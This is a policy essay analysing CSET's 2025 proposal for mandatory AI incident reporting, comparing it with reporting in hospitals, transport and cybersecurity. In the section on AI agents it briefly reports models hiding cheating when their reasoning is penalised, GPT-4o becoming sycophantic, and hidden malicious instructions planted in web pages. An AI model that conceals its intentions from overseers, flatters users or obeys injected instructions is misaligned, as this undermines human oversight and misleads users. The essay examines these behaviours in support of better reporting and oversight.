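# CSET's 2025 proposal for mandatory AI incident reporting

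## 2018 to 2024: what voluntary databases and other industries taught

In January 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal for what organisations should have to tell the authorities when an AI system does harm. It sets out a template of nine kinds of information for each report and calls for an independent agency to investigate serious cases. The brief matters because the United States had no common system for collecting such reports, and legislators can copy the template when creating one.

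An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. In 2023, for example, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa, which had reportedly given bad eating advice to people seeking help. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, through luck or because someone stepped in. Specialists still define these terms differently, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as late as July 2025.

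### Three kinds of reporting

The 2025 brief built on an earlier study by the same two authors, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which sorted reporting by who does it and whether the law requires it. In mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body encourages organisations and individuals to report, often with guidance on what to include. In citizen reporting, members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report incidents, usually from outside the organisation where the harm began.

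Frase and Dixon wrote in *AI Incident Collection* that mandatory reporting produces consistent data with fewer gaps, but its paperwork burdens small organisations, it starts slowly because a law or rule must be passed first, and it needs enforcement. Voluntary reporting is less burdensome, but organisations can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Citizens may be the first to notice a new kind of harm, but they can seldom say what caused it, and their interest rises with news coverage and then drops.

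The most useful example comes from banking. US law made banks file a standard form for any currency transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later amendment added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has free-text fields and lets a bank report anything it finds suspicious. The newer form is harder to analyse but much better for catching new schemes. Banks must file it in some cases and may file it in others, making it a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting.

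### Databases built from press reports

Until 2024, nearly all systematic collection of AI incidents was citizen reporting, and the AI Incident Database was one of the two main collections. Work on the database began in May 2018, and it opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a press report about harm involving an AI system. Editors, some of them volunteers, decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already on file, so five newspaper stories about one crash count as one incident. In September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. A year later, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gave totals of more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports.

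Researchers then label the incidents using taxonomies, which makes them searchable. CSET's taxonomy records the kind of harm that occurred, and separates tangible harm (an observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. A second taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault probably caused the failure. By 2024, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 incidents and the second to 188, each roughly a quarter of the collection.

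When the 2024 study came out, Frase sat on the board of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database. She also co-wrote the editors' paper with four others. The two works are therefore not independent, although both contain criticism of a project she helped to oversee.

The other large collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), started in June 2019 and had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. It also relies on press reports, but it includes controversies as well as incidents and separates harms inside the organisation responsible from harms outside it. The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses in AI systems that could cause incidents, so it is more useful to developers and auditors than to people counting injuries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that indexes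 public reports for policymakers. The number of incidents depends heavily on the counting rules used. Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, over ten times the AI Incident Database's total.

In their 2025 brief, Dixon and Frase searched these databases for the information an investigator would need. They found the names of systems and of the companies that deployed them, but little about the models, their training data or how anyone had evaluated them. Journalists usually cannot get such details, and developers often do not publish them. The databases also had no systematic way of grading severity. Their categories of harm differed, so a researcher could not merge two databases and count incidents. The AI Incident Database has a sponsor, UL Research Institutes, but the field as a whole relied on volunteers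 and on donations that CSET, in a short explainer about the 2024 study, called inconsistent.

Mandatory reporting could plausibly fix most of those defects, but it is less clear that it could fix a problem the editors found in their hardest cases, where some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long afterwards, since many children went into foster care. The scandal could be counted as a single incident or as one for every family, and any count of incidents per year will depend on that choice.

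A related difficulty is that a chatbot with millions of monthly users can mislead thousands of them in the same way even if it seldom errs. The editors proposed filing such cases as "variants" of a known incident when the system, the cause and the kind of harm are the same. Other incidents involve harm to society at large, where it is hard to say how any one person was injured. For example, the database lists a case in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result.

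Paeth and colleagues also distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. A developer may not have kept the relevant logs, someone may have destroyed them, or a customer may have altered the system before it failed. Establishing that the AI caused the harm also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which no log records. They conclude that a mandatory system would have such gaps too. One modest and sensible remedy they describe is the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which marks each technical finding as known or only potential so that later readers can upgrade or discard it.

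### Hospitals, roads and computer networks

Dixon and Frase had to look outside AI for evidence on mandatory reporting. Their 2024 study compared incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and drew four lessons. No single kind of reporting is enough. Data are of little use in aggregate when different bodies collect them in different ways. Reporting should follow a federated framework, in which one central authority sets minimum requirements and agencies or other bodies adapt them to their sectors. And independent investigation of serious incidents leads to better safety rules.

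The evidence for the second and third lessons comes from American hospitals. The National Quality Forum, a nonprofit, publishes a list of serious reportable events, and more than half the states have based mandatory reporting systems on it. Some adopted the list as written, others added or dropped events, and others used it only as a starting point for their own, which makes national totals very hard to compile. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, kept a separate list. According to American Data Network's *Sentinel Events in Healthcare*, the two organizations announced only in January 2026 that they would merge their lists by January 2027.

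Dixon and Frase feared the same for AI. In 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, had recommended sending reports of the most serious AI events to existing regulators. Dixon and Frase objected that a general-purpose technology will produce incidents that don't belong to any particular regulator, and that a focus on death, injury and national security leaves out discrimination.

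In the study's most striking comparison, also from hospitals, New York State's mandatory system (NYPORTS) recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the Joint Commission's voluntary system collected 176 from the same state over a similar period. The Joint Commission asked only for "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. NYPORTS as a whole covered much more, including blood clots and infected wounds. If the 11,028 events included all of these categories, the comparison would be nearly worthless.

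The 11,028 figure cannot include every report made to the state, because the New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report* gives 28,706 for 2001 alone. *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (Flink and colleagues, 2005), the source of the figure, has a table of serious events that require a root-cause analysis, an investigation of why an event happened beyond its immediate cause. Most likely the figure counts only those events. It is uncertain how closely that class of events matches the Joint Commission's, and the state had more reporters to draw on. According to the New York State Comptroller, 263 hospitals and about 1,350 clinics had to report. Still, the gap is more than sixty to one, so it would remain even if the two counts were considerably mismatched.

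The second hospital comparison is invalid. Dixon and Frase compared 103 registered providers in a voluntary federal programme with the country's 6,129 hospitals and called the first number a tiny fraction of the second. But their source for the 103 is a list of Patient Safety Organizations, which gather reports from healthcare providers, and one of them may serve many hospitals. The ratio therefore does not measure how many hospitals took part. Dixon and Frase could instead have based their argument on the responsible agency's admission that its database "does not contain a representative sample" of safety problems.

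New York's records show that a legal duty to report can fall far short of full reporting. In a patient-safety project with small groups of hospitals, the health department used discharge data from the first five months of 2001 to identify patients whose diagnoses suggested a reportable event, then had nurses from an outside reviewer read their charts.

| Event | Reportable cases found | Cases the hospitals had reported |
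|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the legs or lungs | 67 | 16 (24%) |
| Heart attacks unrelated to a cardiac procedure | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Wound infections after surgery | 43 | 5 (12%) |

Reporting improved a good deal once the department had shown these hospitals what they had missed, but gaps persisted elsewhere. The New York City Comptroller (2009), in *The High Costs of Weak Compliance*, found that one small hospital had reported 111.3 events per 10,000 discharges in 2006, while another of similar size in the same borough had reported 6.0. From 2004 to 2007, all the city's hospitals reported a total of 37 medication errors in the categories of death, near-death and permanent harm, and 22 hospitals reported none. The fine for a first violation was $2,000, and the state rarely imposed it. The state had also dropped 22 of its 54 reporting categories in 2005.

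A health department official told the comptroller's staff that the hospitals with high rates were "just good reporters", and some of them were among the most highly regarded in the country. Similarly, in the first years of a mandatory AI reporting system, the developer that files the most reports may simply be the one that looks hardest for incidents.

The transport figures need more correction. From 2016 to 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving, and Dixon and Frase give a total of 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. But the regulator chooses which crashes to investigate, so the 42 did not include every crash it knew about, let alone every crash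 that happened. The second figure also covers fully automated systems, and more such cars were on the road by then. The end date looks wrong too, because the two documents cited for the second figure are from June 2022, so the reports probably came in within a single year. The order clearly brought the regulator many reports, but these figures don't measure how much it increased reporting.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, and pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report hazards as well as actual events. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* puts its total since 1976 at roughly 1.25 million reports. The Joint Commission's total of 176 may therefore be due as much to the design of its scheme as to the lack of a legal duty to report. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the National Academies report that made medical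 error a national issue, recommended a mandatory system for serious harm and death, and separate voluntary systems to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for mandatory incident reporting. For years, organisations that wanted to exchange information about attacks were unsure what they could lawfully share. Then a 2022 law directed the federal cybersecurity agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Banks had to notify their regulator of an incident within 36 hours, and federally insured credit unions had 72. Dixon and Frase had no before-and-after figures for any of these rules, most of which were only a year or two old when they wrote.

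CSET offers thin evidence that reporting makes people safer. It credits New York's data with new surgical protocols in 2001 and with a fall in procedures on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A health department newsletter of January 2004 counts 18 such operations for 2002, after 16, 27, 23 and 35 in the four years before. A drop of eight proves little when the numbers are so small and vary so much from year to year. CSET also associates mandatory reporting with a significant reduction in adverse events, and one of the two papers it cites for this used data from the National Reporting and Learning System of Britain's National Health Service. That system has received over four million reports since 2003, yet *A Safety-II Perspective* finds a lack of evidence that care has become safer.

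The health service may have lacked the follow-up that Dixon and Frase admired in the National Transportation Safety Board, the source of their fourth lesson. The board receives reports of all significant transport accidents, reads the data from flight recorders and similar devices, looks for root causes and publishes recommendations. It cannot force anyone to adopt them, although the road-safety regulator can write binding standards. Dixon and Frase call the measures that came out of such investigations life-saving but do not estimate how many lives they saved.

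## January 2025: which events must be reported and what a report must say

Dixon and Frase argued in 2024 that the United States needed AI incident reporting, and in their 2025 brief they worked out what a report should contain. They first compared existing attempts to record or classify AI harm. Their table lists four databases and ten documents, including federal guidance on the government's own use of AI, although they mention twelve sources in the text, not fourteen. They then examined seven reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They chose components that people in many sectors could easily use, that could adapt to new AI capabilities, and that would produce answers useful to policymakers or researchers.

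No single AI database or framework covered every component. The other industries were more rigorous about two components, near misses and existing safeguards. Dixon and Frase reported no trial of the template, so nobody knows how long a company would need to fill it in or whether two people would describe the same event the same way.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The brief's definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD. It covers a series of events as well as a single one, and it limits harm to four classes:

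- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Dixon and Frase's example is a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on social media in 2023 and briefly pushed down the US stock market. This example does not fit neatly into the four classes, because a trading loss is not obviously harm to property or to a community.

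Dixon and Frase's example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at a junction that happens to be empty. A hazard is an unsafe condition, such as the public release of an untested AI system, that has not yet produced any event. The OECD counts near misses as hazards because in both cases harm was possible but did not occur. Dixon and Frase separate them because a near miss is an event that has happened, so investigators can study it much as they would an incident and may learn what prevented the harm.

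The proposal would require organisations to report incidents and near misses, but leave hazards to voluntary reporting. It excludes broader risks, such as AI making people's opinions more uniform or making biological weapons easier to obtain, because reports about them could overwhelm the system. Dixon and Frase often use "AI incident" to include near misses, which can confuse a reader looking for the exact rule. One sentence in their appendix also contradicts the rule on hazards by making events reportable if they "can plausibly lead to" harm, which is how the OECD defines a hazard. This looks like a mistake, but a legislator who copied the sentence would make hazard reports mandatory.

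The brief sets no severity threshold, severity scale or filing deadline. A fatal crash and a single copyright infringement by an image generator would therefore both require a report, on the same terms. The duty also covers near misses, including harm that someone or something intercepted. A filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answer has arguably intercepted harm, and a large developer's filters might do that thousands of times a day. In healthcare, near misses often make up most reports. Dixon and Frase excluded hazards partly to limit the number of reports, but near misses could overwhelm the system just as easily.

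CSET expected regulators to narrow the scope once they had more data. That is a reasonable plan for researchers, but a legislature has to tell companies from the first day what they must report. The state laws that followed required reports of only one defined class of events, critical safety incidents.

### The nine components

| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident; near miss |
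| Type of harm | Physical; environmental; economic and financial; reputational; public interest; human and fundamental rights; psychological |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors; other factors |
| Severity factors | Level of severity; remediability; duration; frequency; distribution of harm; exposed population size; optionality |
| Technical information | AI system card; AI model card; datasheet |
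| Context and circumstances | Goals and purpose; sector; location; start and end date; who is reporting; safeguards and policies already in place |
| Entities and individuals | AI actors (provider, operator, deployer); affected stakeholders |
| Incident response | Mitigation, termination and other action |
| Ethical impact | Assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles |

Regulators would decide whether each question calls for multiple choice, a rating or free text. Voluntary reporters would use the same form with some fields optional, and members of the public would use a shorter one.

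The seven types of harm also come from the OECD, and one incident can involve several of them. Physical harm means injury or death, and environmental harm includes polluted soil, water or air. Economic harm covers financial loss and damaged property. Reputational harm can affect a person or an organisation. Harm to the public interest covers critical infrastructure and the social fabric, harm to rights concerns rights in domestic and international law, and psychological harm concerns mental health. Dixon and Frase preferred this list to CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm because finer categories make the totals more informative.

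The mechanism of harm is the cause, or more often the combination of causes, which the proposal divides into technical and other factors. Technical factors include malfunctions, security weaknesses, poisoned data (training data that someone has deliberately corrupted) and concept drift, in which the world changes until what a model learned no longer holds. Other factors include weak governance, missing safeguards, and misuse or abuse by users. Dixon and Frase wanted the split partly to separate intentional from unintentional harm, but it can't do that because the technical factors include deliberate data poisoning and the other factors include weak governance, which is usually not deliberate.

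### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Dixon and Frase use the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, to show how one incident can cause several types of harm, and it is also a good test of the template. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of these people. When the confidence score for a match passed a set threshold, the system sent an alert to employees' phones, often telling them to approach the person and ask them to leave.

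The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued the company in December 2023 and settled the case. Its complaint contains allegations rather than a court's findings, but it draws on company records that outsiders could not see. The table compares the complaint with the public entry, *Incident 619* in the AI Incident Database.

| Component | AI Incident Database entry | Inside information in the FTC's complaint |
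|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident | Thousands of false matches |
| Type of harm | Discrimination, humiliation, searches, calls to the police | Customers' complaints, including one from the mother of an 11-year-old girl whom employees stopped and searched |
| Mechanism of harm | Misidentification | Poor photographs, alerts without confidence scores, little training |
| Severity factors | Women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers suffered most | Numbers and locations of alerts |
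| Technical information | Developer "Unnamed" | Two vendors, one with a contract that disclaimed accuracy; no test results |
| Context and circumstances | October 2012 to July 2020 | Photo-quality rules that employees regularly broke |
| Entities and individuals | Rite Aid and its customers | How Rite Aid and its vendors divided the work |
| Incident response | Five-year ban on the technology | Rite Aid kept photographs in use after many false matches |
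| Ethical impact | No assessment | An internal presentation that listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance" |

Even the information in the middle column depends heavily on the regulator. All fourteen news items and commentaries in the database entry date from the FTC's action or later, more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system.

The form requires a lot of judgement, as its severity factors show. Remediability is whether victims can return to a position at least as good as before. A shopper can buy the medicine elsewhere, but a public accusation of theft in front of one's children is hard to undo. Level of severity is how acutely the harm affected people. Here the harms ranged from being followed around a store to a confrontation with the police. Distribution is whether some groups suffered disproportionately. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in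 areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

Dixon and Frase describe exposed population size as an estimate of the people the system harmed, but the name suggests everyone who came into contact with it. The two numbers are very different for Rite Aid, which tried to scan every shopper who walked in and wrongly accused far fewer. Duration is also ambiguous, because it could mean the nearly eight years the system ran or the time one person's distress lasted, which might have been a day or much longer. Optionality is whether people could challenge the system or opt out. Rite Aid's customers could hardly do either, since the company did not tell them about the cameras and instructed employees not to mention them.

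Even Rite Aid could not have filled in the frequency field, which is the rate at which people experienced harm. Its first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. The FTC had to infer false matches from the locations of alerts. One photograph produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores. Another, from a store in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

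The prospect of mandatory reporting might have persuaded Rite Aid to collect such data. But the brief sets no deadline and has no rule for harm that builds up over years, so it is unclear when the company would have had to file, or whether it would have needed one report or thousands.

### Records of what a system did

The technical component should contain three documents. A system card covers the data, models and code of a whole system. A model card gives a model's intended use and the data used in training and evaluation. A datasheet explains how and why the training data was assembled. None of these documents records what the system did in a particular incident. A model card might have shown how well Rite Aid's software recognised clear test photographs, but not the blurry pictures that stores uploaded or how employees responded to the alerts.

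In their 2024 study, Dixon and Frase proposed exploring automatic recorders for AI, similar to aircraft flight recorders, that could capture a system's surroundings or take a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. They also wanted developers to be required to design systems that support investigations. They saw recorders as a supplement to reports and expected companies to object on grounds of trade secrets and security. The most serious omission in the 2025 template is that none of its nine components includes such a record.

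Recorders matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sorted the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- *System factors* include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page containing hidden malicious instructions.
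- *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

One of their examples is a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's orders but sometimes can't, because the order system limits how many requests it accepts. The agent then gives generic advice. A log would show the failed request, but a model card would not. Explaining other failures requires the documents. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, had caused the problem in combination, which a log of a single conversation could not have shown.

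Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. They separate what companies should put in the initial report from what they should keep and give to investigators on request. This is better than attaching everything to every report, because an agent's logs can contain a user's private prompts and browsing history.

An agent's log may also include its reasoning, the text the model writes while working through a task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats this text as especially important because the model's intentions often appear there before it acts. But it is imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators would therefore need to know how the developer had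 trained the model before trusting its stated reasons.

They would also need to trust the log, which usually belongs to a company that its contents could harm. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for an agent recorder, starts from the premise that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. It also notes that providers change their models without notice, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an earlier failure. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records anchored on a blockchain. Such techniques can expose an altered log, but they can't help if a company never turned the recorder on. A reporting law would therefore need to require companies to keep logs as well as report incidents.

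### The OECD's form and CSET's six mechanisms

Two months after the CSET brief, the OECD issued its own form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal of product recalls, and kept 29. Ten appeared in at least three sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

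Only seven of the OECD's 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A valid report can therefore omit the date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer. The OECD wants anyone to be able to submit a report, including a victim who knows none of those things, though such a form would be strange for a company. Perset and colleagues allow countries to make more fields compulsory and suggest that people with privileged access may need additional guidelines. Dixon and Frase's template requires technical documents, which makes it much closer to what such guidelines would require.

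The OECD's form is better on severity. It requires the reporter to grade the event as a hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. Dixon and Frase had put off a scale because judgements of severity vary with the social and legal context. They do vary, but regulators still need some way to decide which report to read first. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) using measurable criteria and CSET's own taxonomy of harm, so at least a provisional scale was possible.

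The OECD also asks about a system's level of autonomy, interactions between several AI systems, and the steps needed to reproduce the incident. The CSET template has no separate fields for these, though all three would be useful in reports on AI agents. But the OECD's form has no category for near misses. The car that ran the stop sign would count as a hazard, as would cars that had merely gone on sale without enough testing.

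The similarities between the two forms are weak evidence that either is right, because Dixon and Frase took their definition and types of harm from the OECD. Frase was also one of the experts who contributed to the OECD's framework.

CSET later published a better way to describe causes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms, grouped by whether the harm was intentional. The three intentional mechanisms are harm by design, in which a developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that creates fake nude images of real people; misuse, in which a user uses an ordinary system to cause harm; and attacks on the AI system itself.

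The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people who should catch a system's mistakes do not. In Britain, for example, a voice-recognition system flagged 97 percent of recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled people's visas as a result. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does not suit its setting. Starbucks used an algorithm to match employees' shifts to predicted customer numbers, which left them with unstable hours and incomes.

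A regulator would learn much more from these categories than from "technical" and "other". In Rite Aid's case, for example, both the AI and human oversight failed. The alerts were often wrong, and employees sometimes acted more aggressively than the alerts instructed.

Hoffmann then checked the categories against a random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failures contributed to 89 of them. The database relies on journalists, so that figure does not show how common such failures are. In another 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders seldom know which model was involved. Hoffmann argues that mandatory reporting would supply such details. It would do so when a legitimate company's product had been misused, but the maker of an app for fake nude images is unlikely to file a report.

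Integration harm poses a different problem for the reporting trigger, because nothing malfunctions and the organisation may not notice any event. Chicago's police began using a gunshot-detection system in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that the system had doubled the number of dispatches for suspected gunfire, to about 70 a day, and that officers were reaching the scenes of other emergency calls later. Because the harm was spread over thousands of calls, the police could not have known from any single late arrival that they had an AI incident to report.

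## January 2025: who receives the reports and who investigates

Dixon and Frase proposed most of the institutional design in their 2024 study, including the central authority, the mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and the investigation agency. In 2025 they added the common template, explained who should use each version, and described what investigators might find.

### From the central authority to the citizen's form

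The 2024 plan lets regulators adapt the central authority's minimum requirements to their own fields, for example to meet privacy rules. In 2025 Dixon and Frase recommended that regulators publish standard forms based on the template. It is unclear whether a regulator could remove a component, the way some American states removed events from their shared list of hospital events.

It is also unclear whether companies would file with the central authority or with their sector's regulator. If a chatbot gave one user dangerous medical advice and another ruinous financial advice, its developer might have to report to two agencies. Cybersecurity already has this problem. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, cites a count of 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements,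 some of them duplicates. The paper also describes a simpler arrangement, in which the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of railway accidents, ecological damage and much else, and forwards each one to the right agency. An AI reporting system would benefit from a similar single point of contact.

The 2024 study requires reports to go to a body outside the company, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. Internal bug trackers and customer complaints don't count. Dixon and Frase objected to existing US guidelines because incident data would go back to the companies involved. But a professional association is a weak safeguard because it may rely on the industry for its members and money, even if it is independent of any one company.

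The short form for citizens covers what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances, but many citizens may never find it. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent. The customer complaints that Dixon and Frase set aside could therefore be the best early warning of a new harm.

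Finally, Dixon and Frase wanted the template reviewed regularly and its components published online so the public could suggest changes. Revision is sensible for a new technology, but each change to the categories makes it harder to compare reports from different years.

### An investigation board for AI

A first report contains only what a company knows, or will admit, soon after the event. Dixon and Frase therefore proposed an independent agency, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant incidents. In 2025 they explained that its investigators could find out how far people trusted and relied on the system, which safeguards had failed, how many people had been exposed, and whether similar incidents had gone unnoticed. At Rite Aid, for example, they could have asked employees why they confronted shoppers based on an alert.

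The transport board's investigators can visit crash sites, read maintenance records and interview staff. Wei and Heim think it helps that the board cannot enforce its recommendations, because companies cooperate more readily with investigators who cannot punish them. Companies also take part for access to the information, and the board is insulated from politics.

In transport, regulators can make an investigation board's recommendations binding, but Dixon and Frase do not name an agency that could do this for the AI board. A hospital regulator, for example, would probably have no power to make a developer retrain a general-purpose model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates accidents and also makes the rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy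 brief of September 2026, proposes a middle course in which developers would have to plan how to fix a failure and someone would check that they had done so.

Dixon and Frase also did not say whether the AI board could force a company to hand over logs or give access to a model, or which incidents are "significant". In 2024 they left the second question to a future classification system, which still lacks a severity scale like those that transport and healthcare use to decide what to investigate. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that a bill in Congress with support from both parties would nevertheless create a board.

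### Questions the design leaves open

Two other proposals answer some of the questions that Dixon and Frase left open. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary federal reporting hub. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a mandatory system for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

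| Question | Dixon and Frase | Croxton and colleagues | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | "Relevant AI actors" | Nobody, but anyone may | Providers of frontier systems |
| By when? | "Promptly" | No deadline | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| What is the penalty for silence? | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| What protects the reporter? | Some systems may allow anonymity | Confidentiality and a ban on retaliation | Not specified |
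| Which agency is in charge? | Not specified | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Not specified |
| Who pays? | Not specified | Congress, $10–25 million a year | Not specified |

"Relevant AI actors" is too vague for a law. The 2024 study uses a UNESCO definition of AI actors that includes universities and end-users. It is unclear, for example, whether Rite Aid, its two software vendors or all three would have had to report. Having several parties report the same event may be worthwhile despite the duplication. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from other sources.

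The 24-hour deadline would suit a short notice but not CSET's full template, because a company cannot describe its response or assess the ethical impact that soon. Wei and Heim suggest a notice soon after a severe incident is discovered, followed by amendments as the company investigates. Federal agencies already work this way for cyber incidents. They have one hour to give notice, and they analyse the root cause at the end.

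The cost estimate covers a voluntary hub but no investigation board. Croxton and colleagues based the estimate's upper end on the mandatory cyber reporting programme, but that programme received $73.9 million in 2024. A mandatory AI system would therefore probably cost more than $25 million a year.

The White House began to settle who is in charge of incident reporting in October 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design the process. A defence official may be a good choice to design a process for reporting hacks and breaches, but is an odd choice when the reports concern discrimination or bad medical advice.

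### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom both teach safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers are better suited to run voluntary ones. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

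Copying this arrangement may not work. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data. That is a good reason to keep some reporting mandatory, as Dixon and Frase wanted. But they hoped for both learning and accountability without saying that mandatory and voluntary reports should go to different bodies. Having separate recipients would improve the design with few drawbacks.

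Wei and Heim also show how companies exploit vague reporting thresholds. When the road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to provide, manufacturers denied that there were defects or that the problems affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had denied. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. Kesari found in a 2023 study that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole, and that making companies report breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. Complaints are a rough measure of harm, but these findings are better evidence for mandatory reporting than the hospital figures in CSET's 2024 study.

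Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. Dixon and Frase would make these reports mandatory without ruling out punishment. GovAI also wants mandatory near-miss reports from frontier developers. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports only when the harm narrowly avoided would have been severe, and keep the rest voluntary.

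Individuals often stay silent because they fear reprisals, and some do so even when they can report anonymously. Anonymous reports are also harder to follow up, so most mandatory systems for companies identify the reporter, at least to the agency. Employees need more protection than companies do. Croxton and colleagues propose disclosing employees' names only to the hub's staff, who could then ask follow-up questions without telling the employer who had reported.

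### Incidents as failed safety claims

Ortega, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, defines an incident differently, as any event that later weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case". The developer would write this case before releasing a frontier system, as a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise find and exploit a security weakness, and support this with an experiment comparing people with and without AI help.

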